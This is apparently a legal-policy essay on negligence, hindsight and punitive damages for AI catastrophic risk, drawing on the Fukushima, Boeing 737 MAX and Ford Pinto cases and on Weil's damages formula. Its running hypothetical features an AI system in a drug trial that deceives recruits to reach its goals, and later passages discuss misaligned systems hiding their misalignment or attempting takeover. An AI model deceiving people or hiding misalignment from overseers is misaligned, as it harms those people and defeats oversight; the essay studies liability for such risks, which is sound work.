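The court found that the forecast was not that strong. The Headquarters itself had given the location and the probability a reliability grade of C, "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D. The government's disaster council did not plan for such an earthquake off Fukushima. The nuclear regulator did not object when TEPCO chose to treat the forecast as a subject for research. In a 2004 survey, six seismologists gave an average weight of 60 percent to the view that these earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench, and 40 percent to the view that they happened only where they had happened before. None of the engineers, academics or regulators whose evidence the court reviewed had felt any urgency.

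*News Watch*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, objects that the court let the government's policy of promoting nuclear power excuse the directors. A more general problem is that the court's reasoning reverses the usual effect of severity. Under the Hand formula, a more severe possible harm justifies precautions at a lower probability. Here the court treated the most expensive precaution as the only acceptable one because the harm was so severe, then required stronger proof because of the expense.

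### What the figures would have justified

The same evidence can also be used in the Hand formula. A 6 percent chance in 30 years is about 0.2 percent a year. If every such earthquake would have flooded the plant and cost 13.3 trillion yen, the expected harm was about 27 billion yen a year. In a second survey, in 2008, eight seismologists gave an average weight of 39 percent to the view that an earthquake off Fukushima could be as large as one farther north. Multiplying by that weight reduces the expected harm to about 10.5 billion yen a year.

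Shutting both plants would have cost far more. Fossil fuel cost at least 6.3 yen more per kilowatt-hour than nuclear fuel, and the two plants generated about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so switching would have added about 420 billion yen a year in fuel costs alone. On these figures, a shutdown was not worth its cost, even if we double the expected harm to allow for an accident at the second plant. The harm would have to be many times larger than the District Court's award to justify a shutdown.

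But a precaution costing, say, 2 billion yen a year would have been worth taking if it removed most of the risk. The shareholders proposed making the buildings watertight, which they said would take about two years. The High Court rejected this, partly because normal practice before the accident was to keep water off the site altogether, and partly because a tsunami could have come during the work. The first reason has some merit, since sealed doors alone might not have held against five meters of water. The second is weak, because a precaution can be worth its cost even if the plant stays exposed for the two years it takes to complete.

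Another company, Japan Atomic Power, had already done something of this kind at its Tokai No. 2 plant farther down the coast. In December 2008 it began work that included flood doors and barriers, and it finished by the following September. At one of its meetings, somebody asked whether it was all right for TEPCO to delay like this. The High Court gave the work little weight because it did not make the buildings fully watertight, and because the court did not think the company had foreseen a specific danger. The work is still decent evidence that partial protection was available, like the radio receivers that the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* could have carried.

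TEPCO's directors could reply with a much lower figure from their own files. In 2004 the same subsidiary had put the chance of a 10-meter tsunami at one of the reactors at slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year. At that rate the expected harm was only about 130 million yen a year, which would justify little spending on precautions. The 6 percent figure was about 200 times higher, but it measured the chance of an earthquake, and most such earthquakes would not have produced the worst-case tsunami. The subsidiary later raised its estimate roughly tenfold, but it delivered the new report in late March 2011, after the accident, so a court could not count it against the directors.

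### Whether the precaution would have worked

The courts also disagreed about causation. The District Court found it highly probable that the four directors could have prevented the accident by giving prompt orders. It cleared the fifth because his failure began only around July 2010, too late for protection to be ready before the accident. The High Court saw no realistic prospect of finishing the work in time even if TEPCO had ordered it in June 2008.

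Evacuees had also sued the Japanese state for failing to make TEPCO act. In June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected their claims by three votes to one. JAIF, a nuclear industry body, says the case depended on whether the forecast was reliable and whether the state could have prevented the accident. The majority decided it on the second question, reasoning that a seawall designed for the forecast tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which was much larger. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* summarizes a 2024 High Court ruling that rejected a similar claim on the same ground, regardless of whether anyone could have foreseen a tsunami above the level of the site.

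Prosecutors declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a citizens' panel forced three of them to stand trial over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019 because it doubted that the forecast was objectively reliable. The Supreme Court upheld two of the acquittals on March 5, 2025. The third executive had died by then. These rulings are a weaker guide to negligence in civil cases, since a criminal conviction requires stronger proof.

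| Ruling | Did the forecast require action? | Would action have prevented the accident? |
|---|---|---|
| District Court, shareholders' suit (2022) | Yes | Yes for four directors, no for one |
| High Court, shareholders' suit (2025) | No, it did not justify a shutdown | Seawalls would not have been ready |
| Supreme Court, evacuees' suits against the state (2022) | Not decided | No |
| Criminal courts (2019–2025) | No | Not the main ground |

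The shareholders said they would appeal, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025), and the Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on their case. *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) reports that the court dismissed appeals in nine evacuees' suits in January 2026, which left TEPCO liable but not the state. TEPCO has to pay because Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable.

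The High Court added that courts should from now on expect more of nuclear executives and require them to act on less specific evidence of danger. Denning did much the same in *Roe*.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a flight-control program that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on November 7 telling pilots how to respond. In December its analysts projected about 15 fatal accidents over the fleet's service life if nobody fixed MCAS, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

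Judging the FAA's decision takes much less hindsight than the Fukushima judges needed. FAA staff made the estimate with the agency's own method about three months before the second crash. They were estimating how often a failure that had already brought down one plane would recur. Nobody has to guess what a reasonable regulator would have calculated, so the dispute is about whether it was acceptable to let the planes keep flying at that level of risk.

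The figure of 15 can mislead because it was calculated as if nobody would ever fix the system, while the FAA was deciding whether to accept the risk until the fix arrived. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* converts the projection into one crash every two or three years. If the average was one every two and a half years and the fix would take six months, the chance of at least one crash before then was about 18 percent. The risk that winter should have been lower, since Boeing had delivered only a small part of the fleet, but even a chance several times lower could still have alarmed most passengers.

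Steve Dickson, who headed the FAA by the time Congress examined the decision in December 2019, defended it. Aerospace America reports that the agency had thought its directive was enough for the time being. The agency had assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within 10 seconds, amid many simultaneous alarms. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) quotes Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, as saying that "we know now" the assumption was tragically wrong.

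That is an argument from hindsight, but some evidence against the assumption existed before the second crash. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure discusses a simulator test, years earlier, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had not told the FAA about the test, so it counts more against Boeing than against the regulator. But the FAA did know about the Lion Air crash, which was also a reason to doubt that crews would cope.

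Precautions short of grounding the fleet were also available. The FAA's directive did not mention MCAS, and naming the system would have cost almost nothing. A jury could find that omission careless without deciding whether the planes should have been grounded.

The drug-trial company was in a similar position after the nurse's warning on September 10. Suppose its engineers had written on September 15 that leaving the system on for another month carried a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The jury would then have a dated estimate of $1 billion in expected harm for that month, made by people who already knew about the deception. It could still ask whether 0.1 percent was reasonable, but it would not have to come up with the first estimate itself.

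### The Ford Pinto memo

A company that writes down an estimate also gives a future plaintiff something to show the jury. The usual example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s with a fuel tank behind the rear axle. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld that amount in May 1981, according to EBSCO.

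In the popular account, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair to each Pinto, so it let people burn. The calculation is real:

| | Number | Value each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicles saved | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
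| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

Ford's engineers wrote the memo in 1973 for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a new rule on fuel leaks. The memo covered cars and light trucks from every manufacturer and dealt with leaks in rollovers, while the Pinto's problem was leaks in rear-end collisions. The $200,000 assigned to each death came from the regulator's figures and was not an estimate of what Ford would pay in lawsuits. The law professor Gary Schwartz explained this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) and pointed out that the trial judge had kept the memo from the Grimshaw jury.

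The correction does not clear Ford, because the jury saw evidence that Ford's crash tests had exposed the tank's weakness and that fixes costing a few dollars were available. It also saw an engineering report that recommended postponing better tank protection until 1976 to save $20.9 million. So Ford did weigh safety against money, though not in the document that became famous.

The myth has lasted because the memo puts a price on a life so bluntly. In 2000, nine years after Schwartz's article, the psychologist MacCoun repeated the popular version in a law review article, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*. An AI developer that writes risk memos has to expect that outsiders will quote the arithmetic and leave out its purpose.

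### Mock jurors and cost analysis

Written estimates have hurt companies other than Ford. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analyzed what burn deaths and design changes would cost. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist Viscusi (2000) tested whether jurors are harsher on a company that has analyzed risks and costs, as regulators routinely do. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a case about a car accident in which the company had declined to make a safety improvement. The versions of the case differed in whether and how the company had analyzed the risks and costs first. According to his working paper's summary, analysis made punitive awards more frequent. The published paper's summary makes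 the weaker claim that even a sound analysis did not make them less likely.

Oddly, Viscusi found that companies received larger penalties when they placed a higher value on life, in line with government practice. Suppose a design change costs $40 million and would save ten lives, or $4 million for each. A company that values a life at $1 million easily rejects the change, while one that uses $3 million rejects it by a much smaller margin. The second company gives more weight to its customers' lives, but Viscusi's results suggest it would pay more. He explains this by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just heard. A juror who wants to teach the company a lesson picks a figure above the one in its files, so the award tends to be larger when that figure is $3 million than when it is $1 million.

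One reply is that the jurors objected to the choice, not to the analysis. Every company in the experiment had left the car as it was, and a juror may reasonably think that a company should spend $4 million to save a stranger's life. For that juror, a competent calculation wouldn't excuse the wrong decision. A less convincing reply is that the jurors only thought the company put too low a value on life, which is hard to reconcile with the larger penalties for companies that valued it more.

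The analysis can also legitimately matter because a company that expected ten deaths and went ahead did so knowingly, while one that never checked may have been only careless. The law makes a similar distinction for punitive damages, which is part of the reason developers may prefer not to investigate.

The published summaries do not report how jurors would treat a company that analyzed the risk, paid for the precaution, and had an accident anyway. A company that could show this might do well, since its calculation would be evidence of care. Viscusi found in a later article, *Punitive Damages*, that awards varied with how the company's economic analysis was presented at trial.

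### A risk memo at an AI developer

Suppose the drug-trial company had estimated in a memo on May 28 that the expected harm was $2 billion, as the patients' expert later did, but concluded that it should deploy because the trial was worth $3 billion to society. The patients' lawyers would read the memo to the jury. Under current law, it would help them argue that the company knowingly ran a terrible risk and so deserved punitive damages.

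Under Weil's proposal, the memo could also help the company. Jurors who trusted the three experts equally would set N at $7.4 billion without the memo. If they had it, they might well choose its figure of $2 billion instead, because it was made before the incident by people who weren't trying to win a lawsuit. The patients could still argue that a reasonable developer would have estimated more, but they would have to point to something the memo overlooked. Anchoring would also favor the company in this case.

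The memo would look better if it also listed cheaper ways to reduce the risk. A jury is more likely to see a choice between money and lives if the memo compares deployment only with abandoning the project. If the company had considered a $50 million test that would halve the risk, the calculation would have shown that the test was worth the money. A record that the company ran the test would be a much better defense than a sound argument for going ahead without it.

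The High Court's approach in the Fukushima case would probably protect AI developers from most claims about catastrophe. If a judge decided that the only adequate response to a possible catastrophe was not to deploy, and required evidence strong enough to justify that to everyone who would lose by it, hardly any forecast about AI would qualify. The seismologists had 400 years of earthquakes to work from, and their forecast was still rated only C for reliability. Plaintiffs would do better to sue over a specific omission, such as a test the developer didn't run or monitoring it didn't install, as the Fukushima shareholders tried to do over the plant's lack of watertight doors.

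N has no such threshold. A reasonable person who thinks a forecast has a 39 percent chance of being right multiplies the forecast risk by 0.39 rather than setting it at zero. Courts are used to asking whether evidence is good enough to act on. Weil's proposal would require them to give weak evidence some weight without treating it as strong.

Judges or regulators, rather than jurors, made most of the decisions described here. The judges in Tokyo explained their reasoning at length, so we can tell where they disagreed. A US jury usually gives only a verdict and an amount of damages. The juries in the Ford and General Motors cases considered car fires, which happen often enough to be counted. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports experiments in which people eligible for jury service made especially large errors when the probability was low and the loss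 was large. State judges had more accurate beliefs about risk and were less inclined to think that any risk at all was unacceptable.

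## Turning the estimate into a verdict and a sum of damages

The jurors in the drug-trial case need an estimate of the risk to decide whether the company was careless and, under Weil's proposal, to set punitive damages. The experts put N at $200 million, $2 billion or $20 billion. The jurors may all agree that the company was careless despite that spread, but they will have little to guide them on how much it should pay.

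### A verdict from a rough estimate

Suppose the company skipped the $50 million test mentioned earlier, which would have halved the risk of catastrophe. The test would have reduced expected harm by $100 million on the lowest estimate and $10 billion on the highest, so the jurors can find the company careless without choosing between the experts.

If the precaution costs more, they may have to choose. The table adds two other options. A delay for further safety work would also have halved the risk. A decision not to deploy would have removed the risk but cost society the $3 billion that the trial was worth. The last column uses the average of the three estimates.

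| Precaution left out | Cost | N = $200 million | N = $2 billion | N = $20 billion | N = $7.4 billion (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | $50 million | Careless | Careless | Careless | Careless |
| Delay | $500 million | Not careless | Careless | Careless | Careless |
| Not deploying | $3 billion | Not careless | Not careless | Careless | Careless |

In the bottom row, deploying was reasonable on two of the three estimates but careless on their average. The Hand formula uses expected harm, which supports using the average. But plaintiffs have to show that carelessness was more likely than not, and a juror who gives each expert an equal chance of being right could conclude that the company was probably not careless. California's standard jury instruction would not help that juror.

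Weil doubts that negligence law reaches the bottom row. He told Filan that courts ask whether a driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians, and he expects them to treat the decision to build or deploy an AI system the same way. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan argues that courts don't fault drivers for pointless trips because social norms permit them, and that no similar norm permits releasing a system that might do serious harm in ways nobody can predict. *Lance v. Wyeth*, which covers drugs too harmful for anyone to use, supports his view.

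### Careless toward whom

The $50 million test was worth its cost only because of the possible catastrophe. Weil supposes that the trial injured 100 patients and did $100,000 of harm to each, $10 million in total. Based on the figures used earlier to update the experts' estimates, the chance of such an incident was about 2 percent, so the expected harm to patients was about $200,000. Halving it would have saved only $100,000.

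The company's lawyers could use this to argue that the patients' injuries fall outside the risk that made it careless to skip the test, like the injured foot in Zipursky's example of the child with a gun. The patients would answer that the danger was a system willing to deceive people to reach its goals, and that this is what hurt them. Weil, who called the doctrine "pretty mushy", told Filan that such disputes depend on how generally a court describes the danger. The general type of harm has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about.

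The patients would do better to point to a cheaper precaution. Suppose staff could have phoned all 100 recruits, for $20,000 in total, to check that they had joined willingly. If the calls had an even chance of exposing the deception in time, they would have prevented $100,000 of expected harm to the patients alone. Under the order of trial described earlier, jurors would have to decide whether omitting the calls was careless before anyone mentioned catastrophe, and on these figures they could find that it was.

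### Why a verdict may not deter

Negligence liability gives a developer too little reason to avoid a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, because the developer cannot lose more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible disaster that would cost $200 billion. A basic safety regime costing $10 million would reduce the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, an advanced one costing $50 million would reduce it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million would reduce it to 0.1 percent. The comprehensive regime costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million in expected harm, so a jury should require it.

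Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of winning in court gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the better regimes. On his figures, a developer that stops at the basic regime has a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion, an expected loss of $50 million. It would pay another $40 million for the advanced regime if that were enough to win, but not another $190 million for the comprehensive one. Weil wants punitive damages to close this gap.

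### Weil's formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one plaintiff's share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages that this plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected compensable harm from the developer's conduct.
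- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Elasticity here measures how much precautions against an injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If measures that halve the patient's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If the same measures reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.

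In his *Lawfare* essay, Weil works through the drug trial with an N of $2 billion. The patients suffered the same kind of injury, so EP and EA are equal and cancel out:

S = $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million) = $20 million

Each patient would receive $20 million on top of $100,000 in compensation.

The elasticities matter when injuries differ. Suppose the system deceived only 50 of the patients, while an ordinary software bug gave the other 50 the wrong dose. If the elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for the bug, the average is 0.6, so each deceived patient would receive about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million. The difference is sensible because fixing a dosing bug does little to prevent a catastrophe.

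The total is still $2 billion, because the elasticities only affect how the money is divided between injuries. If the bug had injured all 100 patients and no other compensable harm had been possible, EP would equal EA again, and the company would owe $2 billion for a bug that had little to do with catastrophe. Weil does not seem to want this. In the comments on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he wrote that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the best precautions against the injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. To achieve that, he would have to multiply by something like EP itself, not by its ratio to the average.

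A negligence verdict causes a similar problem. If the company's only careless act was to skip a test that would have halved the risk, its carelessness accounts for $1 billion of the $2 billion. It accounts for none of that sum if the only careless act was not phoning the recruits, since the calls would not have reduced the risk of catastrophe. The strict liability Weil prefers avoids this problem because the developer is liable for the whole risk of deploying.

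The formula and the example date from 2024. The version of the paper forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* is titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and its subtitle still refers to punitive damages.

### What the developer expects to pay

Weil says he wants developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. Whether the formula achieves this depends on the meaning of CT, which he uses in two senses. He defines it as expected compensable harm, an estimate made before the event. Later in the same post, he describes the task as estimating "how much legally compensable harm the system has actually done", and his example uses the actual harm, $10 million.

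The two senses would give the same award if the incident had been certain to happen. But the chance of it beforehand was 1.98 percent, so the expected compensable harm was about $200,000. If CT is set to that figure, each patient would receive about $1 billion and the total would be about $101 billion, which is N divided by the probability of the incident.

Jurors might instead base the award on the risk as it looks after the incident, about 5 percent, which makes the total $50.5 billion. The table compares all three awards. The last column shows each total multiplied by the chance of an incident to sue over.

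| Basis of the award | Total | Each patient | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| N as seen on June 1 | $2 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| N updated on the incident | $50.5 billion | $505 million | $1 billion |
| N divided by the incident's probability | $101 billion | $1.01 billion | $2 billion |

Only the $101 billion award makes the developer expect to pay N. With a $2 billion award, a developer that cared only about money would skip the $50 million test, because the test could save it at most $40 million in punitive damages. With the updated award, the developer expects to pay half of N, because a dangerously misaligned system had only a 50 percent chance of causing an incident during the trial, and without an incident there would be no lawsuit.

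Another claim in Weil's post is true only if CT means expected harm. He writes that measures that reduce compensable harm but not N would not lower the punitive damages a developer expects to pay, unless they eliminated compensable harm. Suppose a stricter check on recruitment cuts the chance of an incident from 2 percent to 0.2 percent without changing the risk of catastrophe. If the award is fixed at $2 billion, the developer's expected payment falls from $40 million to $4 million. If CT is expected harm, the award rises to about $1 trillion and the expected payment stays at $2 billion, at least in theory.

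### Fairness and deterrence

If 100 companies deployed the same system on the same evidence, about two of them would have an incident. If those two paid $101 billion each, the total would be roughly $200 billion, which equals the risk that all 100 companies created. But each of the two would pay about fifty times the risk it took, and the other 98 would pay nothing. An award of $2 billion against each of the two would match the risk that company took, but it would give all 100 little reason to be careful.

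Economists have a standard argument for multiplying damages this way. In work that Weil and Filan discussed, Polinsky and Shavell proposed that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. If victims can trace only one in four of a polluter's spills, the polluter should pay four times the harm for the one they trace. The argument fits less well here, because the 98 companies without an incident hurt nobody, whereas the polluter's untraced spills did harm people.

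A court should therefore award no more than $2 billion if it wants to charge a company for its own conduct, but it must award $101 billion if it wants developers to take the right precautions. Weil told Filan that punitive damages are meant to deter, not to compensate, which supports the larger figure, though his own example uses the smaller one. The updated award of $50.5 billion is hard to defend on either ground, because it charges the company for something nobody knew on June 1 and still leaves the company expecting to pay only half of N.

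### Hindsight on both sides of the fraction

If CT means expected harm, hindsight can affect both N and CT. A juror who thinks in hindsight that the system was obviously dangerous may double both N and the chance of the incident. The two errors then cancel, and the award stays at $101 billion.

They will not usually cancel exactly. The German judges described earlier rated only the harm that had occurred as more foreseeable, so hindsight may inflate CT more than N. Suppose a juror doubles N to $4 billion but now thinks the incident had a 20 percent chance. The award falls to $20 billion, about a fifth of what it should be. The company would then owe less if the jury thought the deception had been likely all along, but the same belief would hurt the company's case when the jury decides whether it was careless.

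If CT means the actual harm, nothing offsets the error in N. A juror who doubles N doubles the award.

The experts' disagreement also shrinks a little when CT means expected harm, because an expert who thinks the system was more dangerous must also think an incident was more likely. The award would be about $13 billion on the lowest estimate and about $580 billion on the highest, a ratio of 43 instead of 100.

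### Whether anyone could pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats $20 billion as a loss that insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part. Even the nuclear industry's arrangements cover less than that without the government. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the American nuclear scheme, in which ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a meltdown, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

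If the drug-trial company and its insurers could pay at most $20 billion, the company would expect to pay about $400 million under an award of $101 billion, far below N. They could pay an award large enough to deter only if the chance of an incident had been at least 10 percent. Weil seems to recognize the general problem, since he told Filan that his scheme needs a given system to be highly likely to cause a near miss before any catastrophe.

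A limit on what companies can pay also weakens his argument that juries' errors average out. Suppose the right award is $20 billion and juries are equally likely to award $5 billion or $35 billion, so their awards are right on average. A company that can pay only $20 billion will pay either $5 billion or $20 billion, an average of $12.5 billion. Because bankruptcy limits overpayment but not underpayment, even unbiased juries would deter too little.

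### The bar of recklessness

Under current law, the patients would probably not receive punitive damages for the June 1 deployment. Ramakrishnan quotes the second Restatement of Torts, which reserves these damages for outrageous conduct, meaning conduct with an evil motive or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Weil told Filan that recklessness is worse than ordinary negligence and is something "even a normal unreasonable person" would not do. A company that tested its system and believed the system was aligned would usually not meet the standard for punitive damages.

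Jurors could, however, find that the company knew about a serious danger to patients and ignored it for the forty days after the nurse's warning, and they could award punitive damages for that without any change in the law. Ramakrishnan is generally more optimistic than Weil about proving recklessness. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended a dangerous release by arguing that it could not reduce the risk.

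Weil wants to drop the requirement because compensation can deter too little even when nobody was reckless. He does not expect judges to agree, because they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell, whom he described to Filan as "much more prestigious people than I am". Legislatures could drop the requirement by statute, but he acknowledged that they almost never make it easier to sue.

### The constitutional limits

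The US Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), the buyer of a new car discovered that BMW had repainted it without telling him. The Court struck down his punitive award and listed three things for judges to consider: how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what penalties the law sets for similar misconduct.

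*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that had refused to settle a claim against one of its customers. The Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would be constitutional, though it allowed for higher ratios when an especially bad act causes only a small economic loss.

| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
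| *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 to 1 | Upheld |
| *BMW v. Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | Struck down |
| *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Struck down |
| *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 | Sent back, later stood |
| Drug trial, award of N | $10 million | $2 billion | 200 to 1 | |
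| Drug trial, N divided by probability | $10 million | $101 billion | 10,100 to 1 | |

The patients could receive $90 million in punitive damages, nine times their compensatory damages. The company would then have expected to pay less than $2 million for a $2 billion risk.

*TXO* is the patients' best precedent. An oil and gas company made a bogus claim to another company's mineral rights to pay less in royalties. The scheme failed and did little damage, but the main opinion let judges consider what the victim would have lost if the scheme had worked. It borrowed the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. That is very close to Weil's idea of a near miss, so he may be too pessimistic when he writes that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on unrealized risks. If N counts as potential harm, the ratio in the drug trial is 1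 to 1 rather than 200 to 1.

But *Philip Morris v. Williams* probably rules out that argument. A smoker's widow had sued a cigarette maker, and her lawyer asked the jury to consider all the other smokers in the state. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. It added that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm the plaintiff might have suffered. Almost all of N is potential harm to other people. If the catastrophe could have hit anyone on earth, each patient's share of a $2 billion N is about 25 cents.

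Jurors may still consider danger to the public when judging how reprehensible the conduct was, but they may not add up the danger to strangers and charge the defendant for the total, as Weil's formula would have them do. The $79.5 million award survived only on a separate point of state law. Oregon's Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the jury instruction Philip Morris had requested was flawed for other reasons, and the US Supreme Court dismissed its review of that ruling in 2009. The rule against punishing harm to strangers therefore still stands, and it looks like a more serious obstacle than the ratio.

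Weil told Filan that a statute might satisfy much of the due process concern by putting companies on notice. Notice would help with the ratio, since the Court objected in *Gore* that BMW had no fair warning of such a large penalty. It would help less with *Williams*, where the problem was whose injuries the jury was punishing. Weil also mentions, in the abstract of his 2024 paper, diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would at least avoid paying $20 million to someone with a $100,000 injury.

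When courts award damages for a death, they do not count what the life was worth to the person who lost it. If N is supposed to match the damages a court would have awarded after the catastrophe, a quick and painless human extinction would add nothing to N, because there would be no medical bills and no survivors. Weil does not expect judges to take the logic that far, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

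### How closely near misses track catastrophe

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout objects that injuries correlated with uninsurable risk may be hard to find, and that courts would estimate the correlation badly. He also thinks punitive damages would give developers such an indirect and noisy signal that they might spend the money on lawyers instead of safety.

Weil usually replies, as described earlier, that regulators need an estimate of the risk too. He also told Filan that a "rough and ready" version of his scheme would already reduce the risk considerably. Neither reply answers Trout's point about the signal. A developer ordered to pay $2 billion learns that a jury thought its system was dangerous, but not which change would have lowered the damages.

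The correlation matters less for the size of the award than Trout suggests. If jurors estimate N from the June 1 file, the incident only determines which companies end up in court, much as a random audit determines which taxpayers must show their receipts. The correlation matters more for how developers respond. If the same precautions prevent near misses and catastrophes, a developer that tries to avoid lawsuits will also make a catastrophe less likely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* relies on the same reasoning for insurance, provided that smaller catastrophes are correlated with existential ones. If the precautions differ, the developer can take the cheap ones that keep it out of court without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

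Weil shares this worry, so he wants the formula to weight elasticity heavily. But the elasticities do not reduce the total when every likely injury is only weakly linked to catastrophe, as the dosing bug showed.

### If near misses are rare

Filan raised the possibility that a very capable system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with little in between. Weil replied that a system might try to take over and fail, or might have goals so narrow that getting caught would not deter it. Even if one system never has a near miss, he added, a slightly different one might, and a developer cannot be sure in advance which kind it has. He also said the scheme can work without any near misses, as long as developers expect them to be likely.

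The drug-trial figures show how much depends on that expectation. They imply that about half of the companies that ended up in court would have had a dangerously misaligned system. If dangerous systems hid their misalignment well and caused an incident 5 percent of the time rather than 50 percent, the chance of an incident would fall to about 1.1 percent, and the award needed for deterrence would rise to about $185 billion. More than 90 percent of the companies facing that award would have systems that were never dangerously misaligned.

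Weil concedes that his scheme works poorly if developers expect near misses to be rare. He would also require them to carry liability insurance, so that a developer who dismisses the danger has to persuade a more cautious insurer. But insurers pay only when someone wins a lawsuit. He acknowledges in *Lawfare* that if developers and their insurers are both confident that near misses are very unlikely, they may rationally take too much risk.

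Chen and Hua reach a similar conclusion with an economic model in *The Economic Journal*. They find that when AI causes ordinary losses, making developers pay more than the actual harm can benefit society, even when it discourages research. But when developers can direct research specifically at extreme risks, no liability rule achieves the best outcome, and regulations that limit those risks can work better.

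## Rules that spare the jury the estimate

A legislature that doubts whether juries can estimate these risks could stop asking them to. It could make developers pay for harm however careful they were, write the standard of care in advance, demand stronger proof from plaintiffs, or require someone to estimate the risk before a developer releases a system. Most of these changes would still require an estimate, but from someone other than the jury.

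### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the drug-trial patients would have to show only that the system injured them, so jurors would not have to decide what the company should have foreseen. The company would estimate the risk itself before it acted. Phoning the 100 recruits would have cost $20,000 and prevented $100,000 of expected harm, so a company that expected to pay for all the harm would make the calls to save money.

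This works for harm the company can pay for, but the jury still needs N if punitive damages are also meant to cover uninsurable risk. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, presents a model bill, which has no force unless a legislature adopts it. Developers of the largest general-purpose models would be strictly liable if a model caused 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. The jury would not need N because it would add up actual losses.

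The table applies the bill to the drug-trial system, assuming that the system is large enough to be covered and that the company and its insurers can pay $20 billion.

| What the system does | Does the bill apply? | What the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Makes 100 patients badly ill | No | $10 million, if it was careless |
| Does $5 billion of property damage | Yes | $5 billion |
| Causes a $1 trillion catastrophe | Yes | $20 billion |

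The bill would help most with the $5 billion disaster. The patients would still have to prove negligence, and a company taking a 0.2 percent risk of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe would expect to pay only $40 million for an expected harm of $2 billion. Developers that publish a model's weights would be liable for five years for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from other people's versions of the model, so jurors would still have to decide what had been foreseeable, knowing that the harm had happened.

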